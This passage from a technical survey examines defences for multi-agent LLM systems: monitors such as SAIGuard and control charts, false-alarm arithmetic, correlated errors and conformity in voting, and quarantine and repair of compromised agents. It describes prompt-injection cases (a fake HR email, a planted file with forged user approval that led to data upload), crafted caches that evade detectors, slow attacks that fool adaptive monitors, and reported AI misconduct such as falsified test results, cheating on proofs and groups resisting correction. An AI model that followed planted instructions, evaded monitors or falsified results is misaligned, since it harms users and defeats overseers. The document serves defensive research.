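Before the group starts work, a language model reads the agents' roles and permissions and drafts a list of normal routes and possible attack routes through the graph. Security staff then correct the list. During the run, specialised models check each agent for attempts to bypass its rules and each message for planted instructions. If a route matches a known attack, the monitor repeats the checks with a stricter threshold. If a route looks suspicious but none of its steps do, it goes to a person.

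In one test, He and colleagues used an email assistant with three agents that classify, summarise and answer messages. An outsider sent an email that looked like an HR notice and asked the assistant to forward a malicious link, which it did. The attack followed the same route as an ordinary reply, from the inbox through the classifier to the answering agent, so the route alone couldn't reveal it. The monitor also had to detect the instruction in the email and the unauthorised recipient.

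Another test used Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a coordinator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code. A planted file contained a statement that the only way to see its contents was to run it as a program, and a fake conversation in which an agent asked whether this was safe and the user answered yes. The coordinator accepted the fake approval, and the program uploaded a private file to an outside server. A signature check on user approvals would have stopped this too.

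He and colleagues report that their monitor detected the attacks in both systems. They give no detection or false alarm rates, so these demonstrations don't show how often the method works. The monitor is a language model that reads text written by attackers, and He and colleagues admit it could be fooled. Its main advantage is that it can explain a chain of steps, each of which would pass inspection on its own.

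### Checking a message before delivery

A detector that waits for an agent's response can't undo a tool call that has already sent out private data. Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to check each message before the recipient reads it.

SAIGuard keeps a numerical description of every agent, including its role and history. It attaches each new message to the recipient's description and passes the result through a neural network whose layers follow the links between agents. Each layer stands for one round of communication, so three layers estimate how the message might affect agents up to three links away, without using a language model to simulate the conversation. A decoder trained to reconstruct the states of normal groups then reconstructs the estimated state of this group. If the error for any agent or for the whole group is too large, SAIGuard stops the message.

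The limit comes from the errors $S$ in normal runs:

$$\tau=\mathrm{median}(S)+3\times1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}(S)$$

MAD is the median distance of those errors from their own median, so a few strange normal runs don't raise the limit much. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. SAIGuard also doesn't need the number of attackers, which avoids BlindGuard's problem with $K$.

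With eight agents and three attacks, Shi and colleagues report these average rates of attack success:

| Attack | No defence | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts | 19.3% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Misused tools | 54.1% | 28.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| False memories | 51.2% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages changed in transit | 14.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Most of SAIGuard's advantage comes from attacks that use false memories or misused tools, where stopping the harmful text before an agent reads it clearly helps. SAIGuard is barely better than XG-Guard against altered prompts. Shi and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded least often against SAIGuard in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

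These rates aren't comparable with those in other papers. For the same memory dataset, Miao and colleagues report attack success of 18% to 26% without a defence and 7% to 10% with BlindGuard. Overlapping teams at Jilin University in China and Griffith University in Australia developed BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard. In each later paper the new detector beats the older ones, but a test by an outside team would be more convincing.

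SAIGuard's simulation seems to add less than the name suggests. On the memory attack, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. Without the simulation, these figures were 96.7% and 95.2%.

Shi and colleagues motivate the simulation with an example of six agents, in which an attack changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the group's state by 52%. They call this amplification. But if the group's state is an average of its members' states, this can happen only when those states nearly cancel out, which makes a small change large relative to the average. The example would then be weak evidence about how attacks spread.

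SAIGuard blocks harmful messages from outside and asks the sender to rewrite messages altered in transit. Both responses rely on the agents themselves being sound. A rogue agent asked to rewrite a harmful message could write another harmful one. The tests also don't cover agents that drift without any attack.

### Movement of the whole group

A monitor can also track the group as a whole and look for unusual changes in its direction. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method that factories use to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. The monitor asks every agent the same questions at regular intervals and embeds the answers. It places all agents at all times on one map, where points are close together when the answers are similar, then compares the whole group's position at different times. In the paper's experiments, this reduced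 the group's state to a single number $\phi$ per step.

A control chart raises an alarm when $\phi$ leaves the range $\mu\pm k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference period. Helm and colleagues tested this on five GPT-4o-mini agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The right answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning from one another.

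When the chart used a fixed reference period, steps 100 to 300, it raised repeated alarms just because the agents had learned. An adaptive chart, which always used the latest 200 steps as its reference, adjusted to the agents' changing behavior and raised few alarms.

The researchers then made one agent send the others a meaningless phrase instead of an answer, starting at step 400, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the adaptive chart gave a clear alarm. When it took 800 steps, the chart mostly missed the attack, for the same reason that Melegassi's rolling baseline misses slow changes. The honest agents' accuracy also settled at a lower level after the slow attack than after the fast one.

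A simple calculation shows how badly an adaptive chart can fail. Ignore random variation, and suppose that $\phi$ has risen by the same amount at every step throughout a reference window of $w$ steps. The next value then lies above the window's mean by

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(w+1)}{w}}\approx1.74\ \text{standard deviations}$$

The size of the step cancels out, so once the window is full of steady movement, a chart with limits at two or three standard deviations raises no alarm, however fast the group is moving. Only the start of the movement can trigger an alarm, and an attacker can make the start gradual.

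Helm and colleagues prove that for any adaptive chart of their type, a saboteur can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling without detection. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or admit slow attackers. This seems plausible for monitors that measure only movement, but a monitor with outside evidence can avoid the tradeoff by checking whether the answers are still correct. In this experiment, a test on the 40 questions whose answers never changed would have been a good start.

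The tests were also easier than live monitoring. The map used all the time steps at once, so the position at step 500 depended partly on what happened later. For the 100 repetitions that compared slow and fast attacks, Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a simpler program to save money. An alarm about the group also doesn't identify the agent that caused it, so an operator would still need one of the detectors above.

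### Pooling many weak suspicions

If several monitors each find weak evidence that an agent is misbehaving, the operator needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Bacteria that act only in large numbers solve a similar problem through quorum sensing. Each cell releases a chemical, and all of them respond once its concentration is high enough. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) tests whether copying this mechanism is worth the added complexity.

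In Banu's version, each agent adds a number between 0 and 1 to a shared signal, depending on its level of suspicion. Each contribution halves every five time units, and the alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the group's size. Banu compared this with setting off the alarm when any one agent's suspicion exceeded 0.5, and with setting it off when a majority of agents exceeded that level.

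| Rule | Detection, 4 of 20 compromised | Detection, 8 of 20 compromised | False alarms, none compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum sensing | 74.8% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Any single agent | 100% | 100% | 5% to 18%, depending on group size |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Banu concludes that quorum sensing is worth its complexity. In this simulation, only compromised agents report high suspicion, so a majority vote is bound to fail when 8 of the 20 agents are compromised. But the comparison leaves out an obvious simple rule, which is to require any three of the 20 agents to report suspicion above 0.5.

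Banu assumes that normal agents' suspicion follows a bell curve around 0.15 and compromised agents' suspicion follows one around 0.80, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. Under these assumptions, a normal agent exceeds 0.5 about 1% of the time and a compromised one about 98% of the time. If these events are independent, the rule of three detects four compromised agents in 99.7% of time steps, with false alarms in about 0.1%. Requiring four reports lowers detection to 92% and false alarms to about one in 25,000 steps. On this evidence, the added complexity wasn't worthwhile.

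Neither rule has had a realistic test. Banu drew the suspicion scores from a random number generator and used no language model. Compromised agents in the simulation could also be detected because they reported high suspicion, but an attacker who knew the rule would report none.

### Physical evidence in robot swarms

Misbehaving agents are easier to detect when they are robots, because sensors can check some of what they report. If a robot reports a position 5 metres from its neighbour, but the neighbour's range sensor measures 8 metres, at least one of the two is wrong. Measurements from several other robots can show which. The detector doesn't need a model of normal conversation or have to judge what messages mean. However, a robot with a slipping wheel would fail the same test as a compromised one, so the test can't show why a report is false.

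For software agents, the closest equivalent is a record that the agent can't alter. If an agent reports that all tests passed, a program can check that claim against the log of the machine that ran the tests. This check would probably have exposed the false test results at Replit. But a log like this can't show whether an agent's plan follows the agent's instructions.

### Why most flags can be wrong

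Suppose 12 of 1,200 agents have gone rogue. A detector catches 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags about 11 rogue agents, but also about 59 of the 1,188 honest ones, so only some 15% of its flags are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of agents that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

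This problem doesn't show up in the experiments above because they compromise three agents in eight. With that share, 450 of the 1,200 agents would be bad, and 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct because bad agents would be so common.

If an AUC of 80% means that BlindGuard flags 75% of attackers and 15% of honest agents, it would do worse in the large group, flagging 9 rogue agents and 178 honest ones. In SAIGuard's test on memory attacks, 98% of its flags were right. If three in eight messages in that test were harmful, its false alarm rate was about 1%. At that rate, only half its flags would be right in a stream where one message in a hundred is harmful.

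Improving the detection rate hardly helps. If a detector caught all 12 rogue agents but still flagged 5% of the others, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms to 0.5% of the other agents while catching 90% of the rogue ones would raise that share to 65%.

A second check on the flagged agents can achieve something similar. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, about 10 rogue agents and 3 honest ones remain flagged, so 77% of the flags are right. Two detectors that embed the same text won't be independent, because an unusual but honest style of reasoning is likely to mislead both. A text detector followed by a check of tool logs is a better combination. With two checks, however, more than two rogue agents escape detection on average, which may be enough to restart the misbehaviour in a group where it spreads easily.

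False alarms also accumulate when the detector runs after every round. At 5% per round, about 40% of honest agents would be flagged at least once in ten rounds if the errors were independent. An operator can require several flags in a row, but an attacker may act during the delay, and the detector may flag an agent with an unusual role every time. When 59 honest agents are flagged for every 11 rogue ones, it is reasonable to hold back a flagged agent's message for a second look, but shutting down every flagged agent would probably disable too many honest ones.

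## When most of the group is wrong, or the outlier is right

A false alarm does the most harm when the flagged agent is the only one that is right. Medians, Krum and peer-based detectors all use the bulk of the group as their standard. That standard makes sense if most agents are sound and their errors are independent. But agents that run on the same model or read the same notes often make the same errors, so most of the group can be wrong at the same time.

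### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose nine agents review plans, and each gives the wrong verdict on 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong about the same plan is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{9-k}\approx 0.02$$

If nine agents each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

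Most groups are somewhere in between. The correlation $r$ between two agents' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always err together. If each agent's error has variance $v$, the average error of $n$ agents has variance $\frac{v}{n}[1+(n-1)r]$. Setting this equal to $v/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents, gives the effective number of agents:

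$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Effective number, 9 agents | Effective number, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents count as about two. However many agents the operator adds, the effective number can't exceed $1/r$.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number doesn't determine how often the vote is right. For example, two groups of 100 agents might both have a correlation of 0.5 and an individual error rate of 20%. In the first group, all the agents copy one shared verdict on half the plans and judge the rest independently, so the vote is wrong about 10% of the time. In the second, a third of the plans are hard, and each agent independently gets 60% of the hard plans wrong and all the others right. The vote is then wrong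 on nearly every hard plan, or about 32% of all plans, which is worse than asking a single agent.

### Why copies of one model err together

The second group resembles copies of one language model, which have the same weights, so a question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that even separate samples from one model are correlated, because some questions are harder for that model than others. As the group grows, its vote comes to be right only on questions where the model's most common answer is right. Copies with the same prompt also tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and shared notes can give them all the same false fact.

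Discussion can increase the correlation further. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the agents scored about 0.97 on difficult multiple-choice questions before they exchanged anything. On maths problems with open answers, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after two rounds of debate. The answers of 30 debating agents were only as varied as those of about 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others'.

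Variety is an imperfect measure here because a team that always agrees on the right answer also counts as one agent. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at shared errors on the maths problems instead, the effective number of agents levelled off with or without debate. Accuracy under debate and self-revision differed by at most five percentage points, but debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent.

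### Shared errors across different models

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer was right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and there were 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

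All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong answer. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the effective number was also about two on a different task with fixed right answers, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

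Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (0.44) than between models from different families (0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from competing companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, which suggests that better models may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges they tested.

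The type of question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

By contrast, agreement among different models worked well in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which used it to choose between 12 candidate answers from one strong model. This beat taking the strong model's most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the success to different models making different errors. The results probably differ from those on the law questions because open problems offer many ways to be wrong, whereas a multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong option. Agreement is therefore better evidence for a calculated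 number than for a yes-or-no verdict on a plan.

### A majority that outlasts its cause

Conformity can also turn a group against its members' own preferences. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model and each holding one of two opinions. At each step, a program picked a random agent, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory, even of its own earlier choice. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to pizza or pasta.

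Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ is their bias towards the first opinion. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 6% of the time. The group then settles with about 48 agents holding the second opinion, even though its members are slightly biased towards the first.

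A stronger bias can prevent this. For $\beta$ above 1, the group can remain stuck on the disfavoured opinion only if

$$|h|<\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}$$

With $\beta=2$, the limit is about 0.27, so a bias of 0.3 would bring the group back. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with almost everyone on the disfavoured opinion, and it was correct about which groups stayed there. The bias was below the limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

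To find the tipping point, the researchers added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. For $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, their theory predicts a tipping point of about 0.28 stubborn agents per ordinary one, or 15 in a group with 50 ordinary agents. In a plotted run with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents switched a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents had left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues write that fewer than 10% can be enough, but only for some opinion pairs.

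Once the group has passed the tipping point, the new majority lasts even if the stubborn agents are removed. Each ordinary agent still sees a list on which nearly everyone holds the new opinion, because they now supply that list themselves. An outlier detector would make matters worse, because it would flag any agent that returned to the group's original preference.

In this study, "misaligned" means only that the group would not reach the opinion from an even split, whether or not the opinion is harmful. The agents had no evidence, no instructions about the subject and no chance to give reasons, so they could rely on little besides their bias and the list. A clear rule would probably help an agent resist more, but it may not be enough, because Check Point's agent had one and its teammates' example still swayed it.

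### The specialist who saw something else

Even when the other agents are sound, an outlier may have better information. Suppose eight agents read the code of a new program and score it at about 0.80. The ninth reads the security log, finds a data leak and scores the program at 0.10. The median is still about 0.80, a trimmed mean discards the ninth score, and a detector that compares agents with their peers flags the one that found the leak.

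In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested a system in which this is a routine risk. They divided the evidence for 65 questions among several specialist agents, so no agent had all of it. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its key-value (KV) cache, the numbers a language model stores for text it has already processed. The cache can carry much more detail than the statement, but a person can't read it.

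With all the specialists present, the coordinator answered 21 questions correctly. For 10 of these, removing one particular specialist made the answer wrong because the others couldn't replace its evidence. Wrongly excluding that specialist would therefore have led the group to a wrong answer.

Brito and Baquero then compromised one specialist per question and used another agent to filter the written statements. When the compromised specialist argued for a false answer, the filter rejected 33 of the 65 bad statements and 89 of the 188 honest ones. Of its rejections, 27% were correct, barely more than the 26% expected from rejecting statements at random. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 23% without the filter to 20% with it.

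A test that ignored content did much better against crude attacks. For each question, it rejected at most one specialist, whose cache had to contain unusually large numbers compared with its peers' caches. When the researchers replaced part of a cache with random values or multiplied it by eight, accuracy fell to zero. The test identified the bad specialist every time, rejected no honest one, and brought accuracy back to between 34% and 38%. It probably accepted the honest specialists because they can have unusual evidence without producing unusually large numbers.

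This defence failed when an attacker who could compute how the coordinator would respond created a harmful cache with numbers of normal size. Accuracy fell from 32% to 8%, and the test caught none of the 65 bad specialists. Brito and Baquero had also chosen the limit after seeing the data, and rejecting two specialists would have discarded about half of the evidence. Authentication codes detected caches that someone had changed after they were sent, but a compromised specialist can authenticate its own bad cache.

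Agents that object to misconduct can also look like outliers. In DeepMind's swarm, an agent that objected to cheating stopped writing proofs so that it could audit the library. A detector that compared agents' activity might well have flagged it. If the cheating had spread to most of the group, even a detector that compared proofs would have treated the honest ones as abnormal. An operator should therefore find out what a flagged agent has read and reported before cutting it off.

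### Safe members, unsafe group

De Marzo's groups illustrate a broader argument from the Cooperative AI Foundation that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave them to other copies of Claude. Each copy could judge its own piece acceptable even though the pieces together made up an attack. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time can miss the attack too.

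The same may be true of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The Foundation cites research in which agents that were corrigible individually were incorrigible as a group. This could happen if each agent accepts a correction but returns to the old behaviour after reading its peers' messages.

The Foundation also warns of "sudden turns", in which many agents go wrong at once because they share an environment. For example, hidden text in a company's codebase could affect every agent that works on it, even if the agents never communicate. This is a serious problem for any defence that assumes a limited number of bad agents, because that number could jump from none to nearly all.

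The evidence that safe agents can become dangerous just by interacting is mixed. The espionage case doesn't show this, because people deliberately divided the task. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were probably looking for ways to cheat before they interacted. These cases are good reasons to test the whole group as well as its members, but they don't show how often a group of sound agents goes wrong.

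### Evidence from outside the group

An operator needs information that doesn't depend on the agents' agreement, because a better formula for combining the same reports can't solve the problem. Kohli tried methods that estimate each judge's reliability, and the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one.

The easiest check to set up is a fixed reference that no agent can change, such as the original instructions and a few dozen decisions that people have approved. A program or separate model can compare new decisions with it. This would expose a group of reviewing agents that had all stopped asking for tests. Somebody has to update the reference when the task changes, and a mistake in it will go unnoticed.

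The operator can also ask each agent for its verdict without showing it the others' views. This takes one extra call per agent, and a large difference between these verdicts and the group's decision would suggest conformity. This check would have exposed the tipped groups in De Marzo's study, because their agents had no memory and changed their answers only in response to the list of the others' views. It won't reveal an error in the weights or prompt that all the agents share.

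Tasks with known answers can reveal such errors. If a shared error affects 20% of tasks, 14 test tasks have a 96% chance of including at least one that reveals it. An error that affects 2% of tasks requires about 149 test tasks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agents can't tell them apart. The operator also has to keep the answers out of shared memory. The same tasks can help the operator measure correlation, and Kohli found that about 200 examples were enough for this. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method too, because the right method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

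Mixing models brings a smaller gain. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, using teams of models from three families raised the ceiling on the effective number from 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of questions, from 1.8 to 2.9 on another and from 1.2 to 1.8 on a third. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. However, the operator has to maintain several models, and weaker models can outvote the best one. The Foundation recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. This is sensible, but Kohli's results suggest that the monitors and agents will still share many errors.

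Where possible, checking the result is better than counting opinions about it. A program can run the tests, compare a payment with the bank record or verify each step of a proof. This would also recover correct answers that lose the vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. When no program can check the result, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. But a model that audits reasoning may miss the same errors the agents do, and even a program can have a flaw, as DeepMind's proof grader did.

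For decisions that nobody can check directly, the aggregator should keep the minority's report and its reasons alongside the result. A practical rule is to send a report to a person when it cites evidence that no other agent has read. Sending every disagreement would take too much of reviewers' time. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and a person who reviewed all of those would still have missed the 29 unanimous errors. In the security log example, a program could confirm that the log exists and that only the ninth agent opened it, then hold the release until somebody has read the entry. An attacker could cause delays by citing irrelevant files, so the operator should limit how many releases one agent can hold up with unconfirmed evidence.

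## Quarantining an agent, repairing what it touched, and testing the defence

When few agents in a large group are bad, most flags are false alarms. An operator therefore needs milder responses than shutting an agent down, and a rule for choosing which response to use.

### Choosing how hard to respond

| Response | Cost if the agent is honest | Cost if it is bad and the operator goes no further |
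|---|---|---|
| Lower its weight in the result | one good report counts for less | it keeps its tools and still sends messages |
| Clean its input and restart it | a short delay | a bad idea of its own may return |
| Block its links | the others lose what it knows | it can still act through its tools |
| Stop it completely | its task halts, and unsaved work may be lost | whatever it wrote earlier remains |

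Let $\pi$ be the chance that a flag is right, $D$ the damage that a response would prevent, and $F$ the cost of applying it to an honest agent. The response is worthwhile if

$$\pi D>(1-\pi)F$$

In the earlier example of 1,200 agents, the detector flagged 59 honest agents for every 11 rogue ones, so stopping a flagged agent makes sense only if $D$ is more than five times $F$. After a second, independent check, about 3 honest agents remained for every 10 rogue ones, so $D$ needs to be only about a third of $F$. Therefore, a reasonable default is a mild response to the first flag and a harsh one to the second. An agent that can move money or delete a database is an exception, because the damage from waiting could be very large.

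Lowering an agent's weight can be enough to protect a vote. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a shared memory that keeps a trust score for every agent. In a test, an agent behaved well and then began to write contradictory entries, and its score fell by 72%. If an aggregator used such scores as weights, and both bad agents in the nine-agent example lost 72% of theirs, the average would drop from 0.687 to 0.627 and the work would stop. But the score falls only as evidence accumulates, so an agent that does its damage in one action would still have most of its weight when it acts.

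Cleaning the input suits an agent that has just read something harmful. In *AgentSys* (2026), a validator checks the tool calls that a worker agent proposes. If it rejects one, a language model strips the text the worker was reading of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker restarts with its original goal. After a fixed number of failures, the worker shuts down and returns a standard error message to the agent above it. This does little to stop a rogue agent whose harmful plan didn't come from the text.

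### The first four steps

Once the operator decides on quarantine, the order of the steps matters, because some of them destroy evidence that the others need.

1. **Preserve the records.** Copy the agent's context, memory, files and running processes, along with the outside logs. Ending a process discards its context, and rebuilding a service can erase messages, as it did at OpenAI.
2. **Cut its outgoing messages.** This includes shared files, queues and any website it can write to.
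3. **Revoke its keys.** Record the time, so that the aggregator can later decide which signed reports to trust. The agent may have used other credentials that it found or that a peer gave it, and these need replacing too.
4. **Stop its tools.** Cancel scheduled jobs and any helper agents it has started, since they can carry on without it.

A program should do all of this within seconds. If copying the records takes longer, the program should cut off the agent's messages without waiting for the copy to finish. If the agent is making payments, the program should remove its tools first.

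It is easy to forget to block the messages a quarantined agent receives, and a compromised agent can use them to go on collecting private data. Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard cuts links in both directions, but their formula removes only a flagged agent's outgoing links.

### Why speed matters

In the earlier contagion calculation, each bad agent stayed active for two steps and led to 1.6 new cases on average. If quarantine removes it after one step, that number halves to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

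This assumes that the operator catches every bad agent. If a share $d$ of them leave after one step and the rest stay for two, the average number of new cases is

$$R=1.6-0.8\,d$$

It falls below 1 only if $d$ is above 75%. If BlindGuard catches about three quarters of attackers, as its published results suggest, fast quarantine with that detector would only just reach the threshold.

Some infected agents spread an attack much more than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed an attack that spreads between agents' memories. Among agents infected early enough to have plenty of time to spread it, 43% infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the spread. An operator with little time should start with the flagged agents whose messages and files the most peers read.

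Cleaning agents one at a time can fail altogether, because a cleaned agent can catch the same idea again from a peer. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this for a self-copying attack. If each infected agent contacts $k$ others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability $a$, and operators clean a share $\gamma$ of infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles at

$$1-\frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+ka)}$$

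For the most resistant model tested, $k$ is 5 and $a$ is 0.40. Cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle leaves about 95% infected, and cleaning half leaves 37%. To end the outbreak, the operators would have to clean two thirds per cycle, the rate at which the expression equals zero. These figures are projections from a formula with a high contact rate, not observations of a real group. They are still a good reason to pause communication across the affected part of the group, clean everything, and only then reconnect it.

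### What blocking links achieves

Blocking the links of flagged agents reduces successful attacks in laboratory groups. In tests by Miao and colleagues, BlindGuard lowered the attack success rate, averaged over all four network layouts tested, from 42% to 25% for altered prompts on commonsense questions, from 44% to 15% for tool misuse, and from 23% to 8% for one set of false memories.

Better detection would help only up to a point. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled examples of the attack, identified the agents with altered prompts almost perfectly, yet 19% of answers on the commonsense questions were still wrong after it blocked those agents' links. Some agents had probably accepted the false answer before the links were blocked, and others would have answered wrongly anyway.

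*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking links with two ways of repairing a group. The table averages the results over five attacks in chain and tree networks. "Group success" means the majority answered correctly or, for attacks on tools, that most agents resisted.

| Response | Attack success | Group success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 63.3% |
| Block the attackers' links (G-Safeguard) | 20.3% | 81.2% |
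| Replace attackers and correct the agents they misled (INFA-Guard) | 19.7% | 81.2% |
| Repair the source and replay later steps (PropGuard) | 10.0% | 90.5% |

Yan and colleagues developed PropGuard themselves, and the ranking may depend on who runs the test. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, found that false-memory attacks succeeded 6% of the time against their method and 18% against G-Safeguard. The two methods' results were much closer in Yan and colleagues' runs on the same dataset.

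These figures come from groups under attack, so it is hard to tell how much blocking reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Shi and colleagues argue that isolating agents harms collaboration. In their tests, average accuracy under attack was 64% without a defence, 76% with BlindGuard, which blocks links, and 90% with their own method, which cleans messages and leaves the links in place. Blocking therefore helped, and BlindGuard's lower score is partly due to attacks it failed to stop. Miao and colleagues found that blocking caused almost no loss of accuracy in unattacked groups, but their agents all answered the same question.

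Removing agents can also make a group less safe. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of AgentXposed, an earlier method, that expels suspects. On school maths problems with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 18% to 36%, and the majority's accuracy fell from 82% to 65%, probably because the method expelled honest agents. A gentler version that tries to redirect suspects also raised attack success, to 27%, so expulsion explains only part of the damage. With a larger Qwen model, the version that expels suspects had almost no effect.

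Quarantining an agent should disrupt a group more when its members have different jobs, as with Brito and Baquero's specialists, which often couldn't replace one another's evidence. A coordinator is even harder to replace. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites research in which groups with a hierarchy recovered best from faulty members, but that advantage may disappear if the faulty member is at the top. An operator should have a spare coordinator ready before the first one needs quarantine.

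### Tracing what others took from the agent

Blocking an attacker does not correct the agents it has already misled. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with the misled agents. By the third round, attack success under the first defence was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks.

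Files have the same effect, so quarantine after one step doesn't halve the spread if the agent's note stays on a shared board.

PropGuard shows how an operator can trace this influence. It draws a graph with one point for each agent's state in each round. A link connects an agent's state to its own next state, or to another agent's next state if that agent used the first agent's message. A small network scores the responses for risk. A language model then starts from the riskiest points and explores their neighbours, reading the messages, memory and tool results behind each response. A further check decides which states are harmful and whether each problem came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. Harmful states with no harmful state before them are the likely sources.

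PropGuard then repairs only those sources, for example by deleting a false memory or running a tool again, and replays every later step that depended on them, in the original order. This gives misled agents a chance to reach a better conclusion and leaves work that never touched the bad material unchanged. If PropGuard misses a source, however, the replay will spread the same error again. Yan and colleagues trained the exploring model on simulated attacks for which they knew the true path, so it is less certain to succeed on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

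*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair must cover every descendant of the bad material, including summaries and anything trained on it. A later check that the material is gone should use the same list of descendants. This is sensible, but the list contains only the descendants somebody has found, so a repair can look complete while an unrecorded copy survives. This is another reason to log what each agent reads.

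### Restoring memory and rerunning decisions

The simplest way to restore a shared memory is to go back to a copy saved before the first bad entry. This also discards the good entries written since. If an agent drifted for weeks before anyone noticed, there may be no clean copy recent enough to be useful.

The alternative is to delete selected entries. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 30 false entries in a memory and tried seven ways of removing them. The score combines three shares:

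$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{2\,E\,U}{E+U}\times R$$

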